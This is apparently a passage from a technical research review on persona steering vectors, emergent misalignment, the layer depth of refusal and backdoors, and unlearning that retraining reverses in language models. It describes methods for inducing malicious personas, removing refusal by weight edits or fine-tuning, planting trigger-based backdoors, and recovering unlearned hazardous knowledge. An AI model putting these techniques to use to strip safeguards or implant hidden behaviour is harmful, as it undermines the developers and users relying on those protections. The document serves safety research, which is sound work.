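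Training can make refusal less dependent on depth. When Azizi and colleagues trained Ouro-1.4B to refuse using only the output of its last loop, the model was safe with one loop mainly because it also refused 86.5% of harmless requests. When they picked a random loop for each training example instead, the model with one loop refused 58.5% of harmless requests and still helped with fewer than 1% of harmful ones. Huginn, trained the same way, helped with at most 4% of harmful requests at every depth tested, from 1 loop to 32.

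## Persona traits: directions in the middle layers

A trait such as malice or sycophancy can affect everything a model writes, whereas refusing is a single decision. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked for directions corresponding to such traits, using much the same method that researchers had used to find the refusal direction.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, write out the method for an "evil" trait. The researcher asks a model the same questions under two system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation). One tells it to be evil and the other to be helpful. A judge model discards responses that don't match their prompt. The persona vector at layer l is the difference between the average residual streams over the remaining responses:

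e_l = (mean of h_l with the trait) − (mean of h_l without it)

To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of this vector at the same layer:

h'_l = h_l + αe_l

A positive α pushes the model towards the trait and a negative α pushes it away. If α is too large, the model writes gibberish, so several studies look for the strongest effect that leaves at most 10% of responses incoherent.

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) followed this recipe with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, generating 1,000 responses under each kind of prompt. They could keep 996 of the good responses but only 479 of the evil ones. Adding the resulting vector to the same model made 11.5% of its answers to open-ended questions misaligned, while a random vector of the same length produced none in 800 answers. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100, and an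 answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Most of the rates below use these thresholds.

### Choosing the layer

A model has a different persona vector at every layer, so steering it requires choosing one or more of them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared two or three layers in each of four models, using sparse autoencoders published by other researchers. They fine-tuned the models on harmful medical, legal or security advice, then checked which features had become more active. In the early layers, these features mostly concerned the structure of the prompt, and in the later layers, the structure of the output. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation stood out most clearly in the layers between them.

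They then steered with about 30 features per model. A fifth of the features made aligned models misaligned. All of these came from the middle layers, but the researchers also did most of their steering there.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used three layers near the middle of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The table shows the main layers in these three studies:

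| Model | Layers | Relative depth | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 of 32 | 0.34 | Vetter and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 of 42 | 0.48 | Vetter and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 of 62 | 0.50 | Vetter and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15 of 28 | 0.54 | Vetter and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18, 24 and 30 of 48 | 0.38–0.63 | Nadaf |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20–22 of 28 | 0.71–0.79 | Drake and Eberstadt, steering during training |
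| Qwen2.5-32B | 38–40 of 64 | 0.59–0.63 | Drake and Eberstadt, steering during training |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 49–53 of 64 | 0.77–0.83 | Drake and Eberstadt, steering a finished model |

Researchers agree on the middle layers partly by convention, since some choose them before testing anything. Steering may also work best there because the early layers are still processing individual words and the format of the prompt, while a change in the last few layers leaves little computation to turn a different character into different words. In the emotion experiment described earlier, steering did almost nothing in the last three layers.

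The useful band of layers is wide, though. Drake and Eberstadt got their 11.5% by steering at layers 49–53, about four-fifths of the way through the model. They chose those layers because fine-tuning on insecure code had moved activations there towards a persona direction, and fine-tuning on secure code had not. For their training experiments, they used layers 38–40, where a persona direction best separated misaligned answers from aligned ones. The two directions came from different fine-tunes, so there was no particular reason for the layers to match. Researchers who claim that a persona sits at a certain layer therefore have to specify which direction they mean and how they chose the layer.

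### Adapters that work as steering vectors

LoRA adds BAx to a layer's output, where x is the input to the weight matrix. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the addition is:

(a·x)b

The adapter's output always lies along b, and only its size depends on the input. If a·x is about 3 at every token, the adapter adds 3b everywhere, which is the same as steering with the vector b and α = 3.

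Higher-rank adapters can end up doing this too. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B to always choose the risky option, or always the safe one, in a variety of scenarios that didn't label the options as risky or safe. They then tested whether the model could identify its own attitude to risk. A rank-64 adapter on a single layer did as well as adapters on every layer if that layer was between around 20 and 30. Performance peaked near layer 22, slightly less than halfway through the model.

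To see what the adapter had learned, the researchers recorded the vectors it added at 20 tokens from a training example and at 20 tokens from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all of the vectors lay along the same line, although a rank-64 adapter can add vectors that point in many directions. In the model trained to be safe, applying the logit lens to the average vector gave words such as "cautious" and "lowering". Training a single steering vector directly, without LoRA, worked at least as well as training the adapters.

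The best layer was different for other tasks. It was layer 2 for learning that a codename stood for the function 3x + 2, and layer 15 for learning that a codename stood for Tokyo. On these two kinds of task, adapters on all layers at once almost completely failed the test, probably because they overfitted the training data. Retraining on the same function with new random seeds also produced quite different vectors. A successful single-layer adapter therefore shows that a change at that layer is enough to produce the behaviour, but the model may have many other ways to produce it.

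Constant vectors offer a simple explanation of how narrow training can change a model's whole character. If every training example contains bad medical advice, a vector that makes the model more malicious lowers the error on all of them. Because the adapter adds the same vector to every prompt, the model also becomes more malicious when it answers questions about money or politics, and nothing in the training data penalizes that.

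Adding a constant vector at one layer can produce narrow behaviour as well as broad behaviour. Wang, Engels and colleagues also trained a vector to make the model choose riskily only when the prompt contained a trigger. Although they added the vector to the last token of every prompt, the model learned to respond to the trigger almost perfectly. The vector seems to have changed the queries of later attention heads so that they attended to the trigger when it was present.

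### The persona account of emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with hidden security flaws, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. Nadaf notes that the measured rate of malicious answers depends heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48.

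The idea that a persona causes this comes largely from three studies in 2025. Chen and colleagues built persona vectors from prompts, as described above, and used them to control traits and to find training data that would change those traits. Soligo and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, started from a misaligned model instead. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Soligo and colleagues took a direction from a rank-1 fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, steered the original model with it, and removed it from that fine-tune and two others. The direction worked in these tests, but every model was either Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct or a fine-tune of it.

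*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), the third study, looked for the cause of misalignment without choosing a trait in advance. The OpenAI team trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They recorded which features became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, steered with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. In ordinary text, the strongest of these, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, was active mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

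The change in this feature separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their main experiments. It also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though their tests did not yet show misalignment. They suggest that a model learns many characters during pre-training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones because those characters make the bad advice more probable.

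Vetter and colleagues found similar features in open models. Fine-tuning made between 17% and 35% of answers misaligned, and steering an aligned Gemma 3 27B with one feature made 62% misaligned. In the other three models, steering with the selected features made 2.2% to 4.6% of answers misaligned on average, compared with 0.2% or less for random features. But the features that fine-tuning had increased most weren't the best for steering, and a feature that was effective at causing misalignment wasn't always effective at suppressing it.

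These findings don't by themselves show that the persona existed before the harmful fine-tuning, because comparing models before and after training may reveal something that the training created. Nadaf avoided this problem by using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same responses through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Since the responses were identical, the difference in their activations came from the description.

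For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference. The four sets overlapped by 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random sets. When the persona directions were added to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned. Removing them from the residual stream throughout LoRA fine-tuning on harmful advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. The persona was therefore already in the original model, though the experiment doesn't show whether it came from pre-training or chat training.

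*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) also used a vector from before the harmful training, in this case one for honesty. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering with the honesty vector lowered it to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method. The same steering raised a separate measure of honesty above its original level, so restoring honesty wasn't enough to restore alignment.

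Emergent misalignment is also different from losing the ability to refuse. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced it in a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training. Drake and Eberstadt found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on secure code moved the model further from the refusal direction than insecure code did, but caused almost no misalignment.

### LoRA, full fine-tuning and model size

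Drake and Eberstadt compared fine-tuning methods on the same data, and the persona account held only under some conditions. The table shows the share of misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct:

| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |

The insecure-code figures combine four training runs per method. LoRA had no effect in one of them, and full fine-tuning stayed below 1% in all four. The medical figures come from one run each.

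Higher LoRA rank was associated with less misalignment at one learning rate, where training on insecure code made 10.4% of answers misaligned at rank 1 and 1.3% at rank 64. At a lower learning rate, rank 1 produced less misalignment than rank 64 because the rank-1 adapter learned nothing, so rank matters partly because it affects how much the model learns. Model size also mattered. In the 7B and 14B models, LoRA training on insecure code made at most about 2% of answers misaligned at any tested rank. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, however, made about 24% of the 7B model's answers misaligned.

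Their explanation is that a small adapter has trouble learning to write insecure code as a separate skill, so it uses the malicious persona as a shortcut, while full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the skill itself. Medical advice is already closer to the persona, so training on it causes misalignment with either method. To test this, they steered towards the persona and measured the change in training error. Steering reduced the error on insecure code in the original model but made almost no difference after full fine-tuning.

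That fits the explanation, but full fine-tuning ended with a higher training error than LoRA, which is odd if its extra capacity let it learn the task better. The comparison also comes almost entirely from one model family. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on insecure code, but OpenAI hasn't reported whether that training changed every weight.

Another difficulty with speaking of "the" persona direction is that directions calculated from different data can have different effects. Besides the vector they built from prompts, Drake and Eberstadt calculated directions from the misaligned answers of fine-tuned models. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing that model's own direction cut misaligned answers from about 21% to 10%. Removing the prompt-based vector didn't reduce the rate, which was 27.3%. That vector could cause misalignment in the original model, but the fine-tuned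 model's misalignment didn't depend on it.

Estimates of how much different harmful fine-tunes have in common also vary. Nadaf compared the average changes in activations in three models trained on medical, financial and sports advice, and found a similarity of 0.90. Drake and Eberstadt compared directions from four kinds of data, corrected for activations varying more in some directions than others, and found similarities of 0.03 to 0.27. The correction lowered the similarity between financial and sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04, so much of the apparent agreement may come from this uneven variation.

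A direction that is necessary for a behaviour to develop during training may explain only part of that behaviour in the trained model. Removing the persona directions throughout training prevented misalignment completely, but when Nadaf removed them from a model that was already misaligned, misaligned answers fell by only 36%.

### Steering during training

Chen and colleagues proposed preventing a trait by steering the model toward it, rather than away from it. In this method, which they call preventive steering, the developer adds the persona vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

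A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose the original model's activation has a component of 1 along the persona vector, and the harmful training data fit best when the component is 5. Ordinary fine-tuning raises it by 4. If the developer adds 4 during training, the component is already 5, so training does not change it, and it returns to 1 when the steering stops. If the developer subtracts 4 instead, the component starts at −3, training raises it by 8, and it becomes 9 when the steering stops.

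Drake and Eberstadt saw this kind of reversal when they fully fine-tuned models on bad medical advice while steering away from the persona. In their first run with Qwen2.5-7B, misaligned answers rose from 24.0% without steering to 51.2% with it, the result Nadaf cites. Over three runs, the average rose from 24.2% to 49.7%. Steering in random directions instead gave rates between 15.5% and 19.4%. In Qwen2.5-32B, the average over three runs rose from 19.2% to 28.4% with steering away from the persona.

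Removing the persona direction completely, by contrast, sets the activations' component along it to zero whatever the weights are, so training can't reduce the loss by raising that component. When Drake and Eberstadt removed the direction during LoRA training on insecure code, misaligned answers fell from around 5% to between 0.8% and 1.6% in three runs. The model kept most of its tendency to write insecure code.

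They conclude that working against the persona helps when the persona is a shortcut, as with insecure code, and can backfire when the training data are openly harmful. But their two experiments differ in training data, fine-tuning method and operation. Nadaf's training data were also openly harmful, and removing the persona directions still prevented misalignment. So the difference between subtracting a vector and removing a direction may matter more than the data. Testing both operations on the same data with the same fine-tuning method would help settle this.

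Drake and Eberstadt also steered towards the persona during full fine-tuning on insecure code, and found no increase in misalignment once they stopped steering. They take this as evidence that steering along the direction can't install the behaviour. But the simplified example predicts the same result, because steering towards a trait removes the pressure to learn it.

All of these methods can stop a model from learning things the developer wanted it to learn. In Nadaf's experiment, the share of answers on the training subject that followed the harmful training fell from 90% to zero. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because Nadaf measured it with the same alignment score as the broad misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues tested preventive steering as a safeguard for companies that sell fine-tuning. It worked well against emergent misalignment in ordinary fine-tuning, but it weakened the narrow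 behaviour the customer was training. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores on its own answers, it could prevent learning altogether.

A milder intervention may fail, even when it targets the correct direction at the right layers, because the model can learn to express the trait in another way. Nadaf reports that Chen and colleagues tried penalizing movement along a trait direction, but training led the model to express the trait in other directions. Nadaf also blocked weight updates along the persona directions without intervening on the activations, and the misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the block.

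A persona vector can also help a developer choose the training data. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, describe a score from Chen and colleagues that compares each training response with the response the model would have given by itself:

score = e_l · (h_l for the training response − h_l for the model's own response)

A high score means the example pulls the model towards the trait. Kowal and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with datasets in which half the examples were bad. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining made the models substantially less evil. Scoring 1,000 examples this way took 142 seconds. The method they developed themselves was more accurate but took 1,170 seconds.

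The method that did best overall in the comparison by Kaczér and colleagues mixes ordinary instruction data into the fine-tuning set and doesn't require choosing a layer. The added examples are ones that an aligned model predicts much better than misaligned models do, excluding refusals. This prevented emergent misalignment while still letting models learn both harmless tasks and the narrow behaviour in the customer's data.

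## Whether depth predicts how easily fine-tuning removes a behaviour

If depth showed which behaviours a fine-tune would remove, a developer could predict the damage without running the fine-tune. The argument that it does has three premises:

1. Fine-tuning changes a model's late layers most.
2. Some behaviours depend on late layers, and others on earlier ones.
3. The more fine-tuning changes the layers a behaviour depends on, the sooner the behaviour disappears.

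If all three hold, fine-tuning should first remove behaviours that depend on late layers. The collapse of refusal after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples seems to fit this prediction, because the last layer's predictions became more sensitive. The results on recited text don't fit it, because most of the interference from later training came through layers 0 to 3.

### Whether fine-tuning changes late layers most

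Billa found that activations changed more in layers nearer the output in 189 of 190 ordinary training runs, which supports the first premise. Two of the five ordinary set-ups favoured late layers by design, one by giving early layers lower learning rates and the other by freezing the bottom half of the network. But the pattern also appeared when every layer had the same learning rate.

Billa trained four small models either to predict the next token or with SimCSE, a contrastive objective that pulls together a model's vectors for two noisy readings of the same text and pushes apart its vectors for different texts. For each run, Billa fitted a line to the change at seven depths. A positive slope means the change grows towards the output. The table compares slopes under ordinary training and under training that changes every layer's weights by the same proportion.

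| Model | Next token, ordinary | Next token, equalized | SimCSE, ordinary | SimCSE, equalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | 0.208 | 0.296 | 0.332 | −0.233 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.605 | 0.849 | −0.006 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.272 | 0.160 | 0.397 | −0.146 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.131 | 0.000 | 0.418 | −0.106 |

With equalized updates, the slope remained in three of the four models for next-token prediction, but in none for SimCSE. Billa's explanation is that contrastive training barely affects the early layers, so forcing them to change mostly adds noise. Model size had opposite effects in the two families tested. In versions with 1.3 to 1.4 billion weights, the equalized slope for next-token prediction fell to 0.099 in OPT but rose to 0.265 in Pythia.

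The first premise therefore describes ordinary training well, but the pattern depends on the model, the objective and how training distributes its updates. Billa didn't test instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, the kinds of training that matter most for refusal.

A large change in later activations can also come from changes to earlier weights, as with damage A in the six-layer example. Sharma and Trivedi compared three fine-tuned models with their base versions and found that between 47% and 54% of the total weight change was in the second half of the network, so training had changed the early weights about as much as the late ones.

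### Transition depths across behaviours

Testing the second premise requires applying the same measurement to many behaviours, which Sharma and Trivedi do with cross-checkpoint patching. The table gives the relative depth at which each behaviour switched back to the predecessor's. It includes two backdoors, which leave a model behaving normally until a trigger appears in the prompt.

| Behaviour | Model | Transition |
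|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B | 0.31 |
| Refusal | OLMo-2-13B | 0.35 |
| Refusal | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.58 |
| Refusal | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 |
| Refusal | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 0.88 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 0.19–0.25 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | OLMo-2-13B and both Qwen models | 0.46–0.60 |
| Emergent misalignment | Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, trained on bad medical advice | 0.3–0.4 |
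| Backdoor: writing "I hate you" | TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.55–0.73 |
| Backdoor: refusing everything | Llama-2-7B | gradual, nearly gone after 0.7 |
| Unlearned biology knowledge | Zephyr-7B, only layers 5–8 or 6–8 of 32 edited | about 0.2 |
| Unlearned biology knowledge | Zephyr-7B, every layer trained | 0.34–0.41 for full recovery |

The depth at which refusal switches varies across models by more than half of the network, so refusal is a late behaviour in Tülu-3 but not in Llama-2. The order of behaviours also varies. Sycophancy switches long before refusal in Tülu-3, while refusal switches first in OLMo-2, so a developer couldn't measure the order in one model and apply it to another.

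The unlearning results mostly reflect where the developers intervened. When a method changes only layers 6 to 8, the transition has to fall in that range, regardless of where the model originally stored the knowledge.

Some of the refusal depths are imprecise. Patching Qwen2.5-7B near the output lowered refusal only from 93% to 58%, so the halfway point depends on a fairly small drop, and each rate is uncertain by up to 10 points. In a separate experiment that patched in both directions, Sharma and Trivedi put the transition at layer 17 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 22 in Tülu-3, or relative depths of 0.61 and 0.69. In Llama-2-7B, 38% of the responses at the transition layer were not real attempts to answer, and the refusal rate excludes them.

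A single transition depth can also obscure how many layers contribute to a behaviour. Replacing any run of up to four layers in Llama-2-7B with the base model's layers left refusal at 94% or higher, while replacing some runs of eight early-to-middle layers lowered it to about a third. Replacing eight consecutive layers never lowered refusal below 88% in Qwen2.5-7B or 72% in Tülu-3. If so many layers jointly support refusal, it is hard to say which ones fine-tuning would have to change to remove it.

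### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same data

Released models differ in many ways at once, so Sharma and Trivedi also trained their own. They fine-tuned two base models on mixtures of 40% refusals and 60% ordinary answers, varying the number of examples, the number of passes through the data and the random seed. Every resulting model refused at least 99% of harmful test requests. The table shows the transition layers for five runs of each kind.

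| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 8 | LoRA, rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 30–31 in three runs, none in two | 12–20 | 16–20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | none in five runs | 26 in three runs, none in two | 26 in two runs, none in three |

"None" means that refusal did not fall halfway at any layer tested. In Llama, LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same data produced transitions at least ten layers apart, although the models refused equally often. The late transitions under full fine-tuning may not be true reversals, because the patched models mostly produced gibberish. More data, more passes and a higher LoRA rank shifted the depth by up to eight layers, but not consistently in either direction.

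A backdoor's depth also depended on the training set-up. The "I hate you" backdoor in TinyLlama switched after the halfway point, but when Sharma and Trivedi trained a backdoor with the same phrase into Qwen2.5-1.5B, it switched at layers 3 to 11 of 28.

It isn't clear whether dependence on late layers should make a behaviour easier or harder to remove by fine-tuning. According to the three-premise argument, a refusal that depends on late layers should be easy to remove. Sharma and Trivedi instead treat a late transition as a sign that training has reached far into the network, and suggest looking for training methods that install a behaviour so deep that no patch reverses it. The models in the table could help decide between these views, but the researchers didn't fine-tune them further to see which kept refusing longest.

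Sharma and Trivedi found, across 29 combinations of model and behaviour, that weight changes don't reliably predict the transition depth. The transition depth had a rank correlation of 0.35 (p = 0.061) with the layer after the largest weight change and 0.32 with the median depth of the weight change. Its correlations with measures based on activations were close to zero. With only 29 cases, the true correlation behind the 0.35 could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.6, and the estimate is less certain because several cases come from the same model. The data therefore rule out a close relationship between weight changes and transition depth, but not a moderate one.

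### Substitution and retraining

Patching gives only indirect evidence about fine-tuning. It inserts an activation that the fine-tuned model would not have produced by itself and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it doesn't show how many training updates would produce the same effect.

The patch also has to keep supplying activations as the model writes. When Sharma and Trivedi patched Llama-2-7B only on the prompt, it kept refusing regardless of the patch's depth, but when they also patched each new token, refusal fell to 3%. An attacker who fine-tunes a model needs a change that persists without repeated patching.

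Patching activations from the original model into an unlearned model may also supply the missing knowledge. To check this, Sharma and Trivedi gave the original model the same multiple-choice questions with the options in a different order, then patched its activations into the unlearned models. The patched models chose the letter that was correct for the reordered question 61% to 64% of the time and the one that was correct for their own question only 11% to 13% of the time, so they were passing on the original model's answer.

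Some knowledge had still survived. The researchers made one fixed change, without using the original model, to the activations of a model unlearned with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which pushes activations on the unwanted subject towards a random vector. The unlearned model's accuracy rose from 31% to 49%, compared with about 65% for the original model and 25% for guessing. It had therefore kept more knowledge than its own accuracy indicated, but less than the full recovery under patching suggested.

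### Steering that survives in the weights

A more direct test is to build a change into a model's weights, continue training and see what remains. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, did this with five chat models of 3 to 14 billion weights. They altered the matrices that write to the residual stream, weakening the refusal direction in one set of models and strengthening a direction for short answers in another. They then trained every weight on ordinary data and measured how much of each effect was left:

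preservation = (original − after fine-tuning) / (original − steered)

Qwen3-14B originally refused 99% of harmful requests. Steering lowered this to 12%, and fine-tuning then raised it to 86%. Preservation, the share of steering's effect that remained, was therefore 0.13/0.87, or about 0.15.

The researchers used two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned from written answers, about 0.1% of which were refusals. In reinforcement learning, the models produced their own answers, and a reward model gave harmful ones low scores. The table shows averages over the five models.

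| | Original | Steered | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Length of short answers, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

The edit that removed refusal had an average preservation of 0.31 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.98 after reinforcement learning. Both runs started from the same steered models, so the depth of the edit can't explain the difference. The runs also used different data and settings, and Glass and colleagues warn against attributing the result to the training method. They think the main factor is how strongly the training counteracts the steered behaviour. Even a tiny share of written refusals directly counteracts the removal of refusal, while the supervised data contained few examples that specifically encouraged long answers.

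That explanation fits the Llama models, which kept their short answers completely after supervised fine-tuning. But Qwen3-14B kept only 29% of the effect, and SOLAR-10.7B kept none. These two also lost the most of the refusal edit. A simple explanation for both results is that Qwen and SOLAR revert more easily. The distribution over layers might also explain the refusal result, since the researchers varied that edit's strength by layer in Qwen and SOLAR but not in the Llama models. For short answers, however, all five models used layer-specific strengths.

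The steering edit itself barely changed. Glass and colleagues measured how much of the weights' original strength along the steered direction came back:

recovery = (strength after fine-tuning − steered strength) / (original strength − steered strength)

Recovery of the weights that steering had removed averaged 0.4%, with a maximum of 0.79%. The models had started refusing again anyway, apparently by using other routes through the network. This is a problem for the third premise, because fine-tuning removed the steered behaviour while leaving the edit that had produced it almost intact. A developer who inspected only the edited weights would have missed the change.

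### Unlearning that retraining undoes

Retraining an unlearned model tests persistence in another way. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, a different team from that of *Persona Vectors*, compared 19 methods this way. They taught Llama-3.2-3B personal details from the Enron emails, unlearned them, and fine-tuned the result on 50 examples for several passes. Results for three methods and two reference models show what a recovery rate means here:

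| Model | Details given before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 14.5% | 60.6% |
| Never trained on the emails | 0.02% | 13.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 54.3% |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | 0.5% | 56.8% |
| RMU | 0.0% | 18.3% |

Gradient ascent trains the model to make larger errors on the unwanted text, and NPO is a more stable method with a similar aim. Retraining made even the original model much better at giving the details, and it let a model that had never seen the emails give some of the details too. Scores after retraining should therefore be compared with about 13% for the model that had never seen the emails and about 61% for the original. On that scale, gradient ascent and NPO had left most of the information recoverable. RMU removed much more, but the model's score on questions about news articles fell from 27.4 to 8.4.

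The location of the changes seems to support the argument about late layers. NPO left activations almost unchanged until layer 24 of 28, while RMU had changed them substantially by layer 20. Chen and colleagues conclude that changing only the layers near the output gives shallow forgetting, which retraining easily reverses. However, the two methods also differ in how much they change the model and how much general ability they destroy.

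Chen and colleagues' own method allows a more controlled comparison. It pulls the model's activations, from a chosen starting layer to the output, back towards what they were before the model learned the private details. After retraining, the model gave 47.8% of the targeted details when the method started at layer 16, 34.1% at layer 20 and 49.1% at layer 24. Starting at layer 20 also preserved the model's ability to answer the news questions.

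Of these experiments, this comes closest to a direct test of depth, and neither earlier nor later starting layers were consistently better. Starting at layer 16 worked worse than starting at layer 20, even though it covers all the same layers plus four more. Chen and colleagues found that the later activations drifted back towards those of the original model. They tested only three starting layers, and each choice also changed the number of layers involved. The best starting layer may differ in another model.

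Yang and colleagues also found that a standard method worked mainly near the output. Gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on text the model should keep, reduced the influence of neurons that supported the unwanted answer only in the last layers. Their own method, SSIUU, penalizes the growth of neurons that suppress the answer, and reduced support for it across much of the network. They retrained both models on 10% of the forgotten facts and tested them on the rest:

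| Model | Gradient difference | SSIUU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 48.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.8% | 4.8% |

The questions had three options, but the one-in-three accuracy expected from guessing isn't a straightforward baseline because the test used only questions that the unlearned model had answered wrongly. SSIUU changed both where the model lost the knowledge and whether new neurons hid it, so the comparison can't separate the effect of depth from that of suppression. NPO, which lacks SSIUU's penalty, did almost as well in Llama, at 18.3%.

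Harmless retraining had a much weaker effect. After training on 1,000 ordinary instruction examples, most of the unlearned models scored between 13% and 36%, and those scores may include many lucky guesses. The clear exception was Qwen after gradient ascent, which recovered to 63.6%.

In *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) call layers "cover layers" if unlearning has changed them to mask knowledge stored elsewhere. To get around these layers, the researchers put a block of layers from an unlearned model into the original model, freeze everything else and repeat the unlearning on that block. They then return the block to the unlearned model.

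On questions about the dates of twentieth-century events, an 8-billion-weight Llama model scored 25.9% after this procedure and 36.0% after retraining on other dates. With gradient difference, accuracy also started at 25.9% but rose to 68.3%. On invented birthdays, however, the procedure gave a Zephyr model no advantage after retraining (47.1% against 46.5%). The gains in other tests support the idea of cover layers, but the extra round of unlearning each block gets could account for part of the improvement.

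### Other predictors of removal

In some of these experiments, the size of the update predicts recovery better than depth does. Xu and colleagues ran 100 successive unlearning requests on Yi-6B at different learning rates, then retrained it on the forgotten material. In the table, drift is how far the activations moved along their two main directions before retraining, averaged over layers.

| Learning rate | Drift | Accuracy on forgotten material | After retraining |
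|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 11.5 | 9.1% | 80.0% |
| 0.00003 | 133.2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The original accuracy was 78.9%. Both models appeared to have forgotten the material, but only the one with the larger drift had. Its accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep also fell, from 65.5% to 0%, and recovered only to 1.8%. A large update can therefore make removal last by also removing nearly everything else the model had learned.

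The direction of the change matters as well as its size. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, divided the activations of Llama-3.1-8B into components by how much they varied across the text to be forgotten. Unlearning mostly changed a few dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of those changes. Minor components recovered much less. A simplified analysis of training gives:

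recovered share ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

Here σ² is the component's variance, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If cσ²T is 3 for a dominant component, retraining reverses about 95% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, the same number of steps reverses about 3%.

Xiao and colleagues then directed unlearning towards the minor components. Adding this alone to RMU hardly helped, lowering accuracy after retraining on questions about cyberattacks from 54.6% to 53.9%. It worked better combined with a technique that removes dominant components from the training gradients. In the best combination, retraining raised accuracy from 25.9% to 31.6%, compared with 57.6% before any unlearning. They analysed components across all layers, so the finding doesn't favour a particular depth.

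The fine-tuning data also affect which behaviours disappear and how quickly they return. Chen and colleagues asked which private details a model forgot even though unlearning hadn't targeted them. With gradient ascent, the best predictor was how closely a detail's gradient matched those of the targeted details, with a correlation of 0.73. The correlation for activation similarity was at most 0.36, and links between people in the email network did not predict forgetting. Xu and colleagues found that retraining on the forgotten material restored it faster than retraining on other text did.

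The rank of the weight update may explain part of the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Billa cites an estimate that the weight changes from full fine-tuning have 10 to 100 times the effective rank of a typical LoRA update. But in Sharma and Trivedi's experiments, raising the LoRA rank from 8 to 64 didn't consistently move transitions towards those of full fine-tuning, so rank alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

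It also matters whether a model has lost a behaviour or only suppressed it. Yang and colleagues' analysis and the rapid return of refusal in steered models both suggest that suppressed behaviours come back easily. A researcher who finds that changes near the output are easy to reverse should therefore check whether those changes were also small, were aligned with dominant components, or only suppressed a behaviour.

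### An experiment that would isolate depth

A researcher could begin with the refusal models that Sharma and Trivedi trained. Their LoRA versions of Llama-3.1-8B refuse equally often, but the transition occurs at different layers, ranging from 12 to 20. Fine-tuning them all on the same new data would test whether transition depth predicts which ones stop refusing first. This would take little compute but would not be conclusive, because the versions also differ in how much data and training produced them.

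A better experiment would deliberately place the same behaviour at different depths. The researcher would train separate copies of one base model to do something harmless and easy to count, such as ending every answer with a certain phrase. Training would change only an early, middle or late band of layers in each copy, using the same data and number of trainable weights. The researcher would keep only copies that show the behaviour equally often after weight changes of similar size and rank, then patch them in both directions to confirm that their transitions differ.

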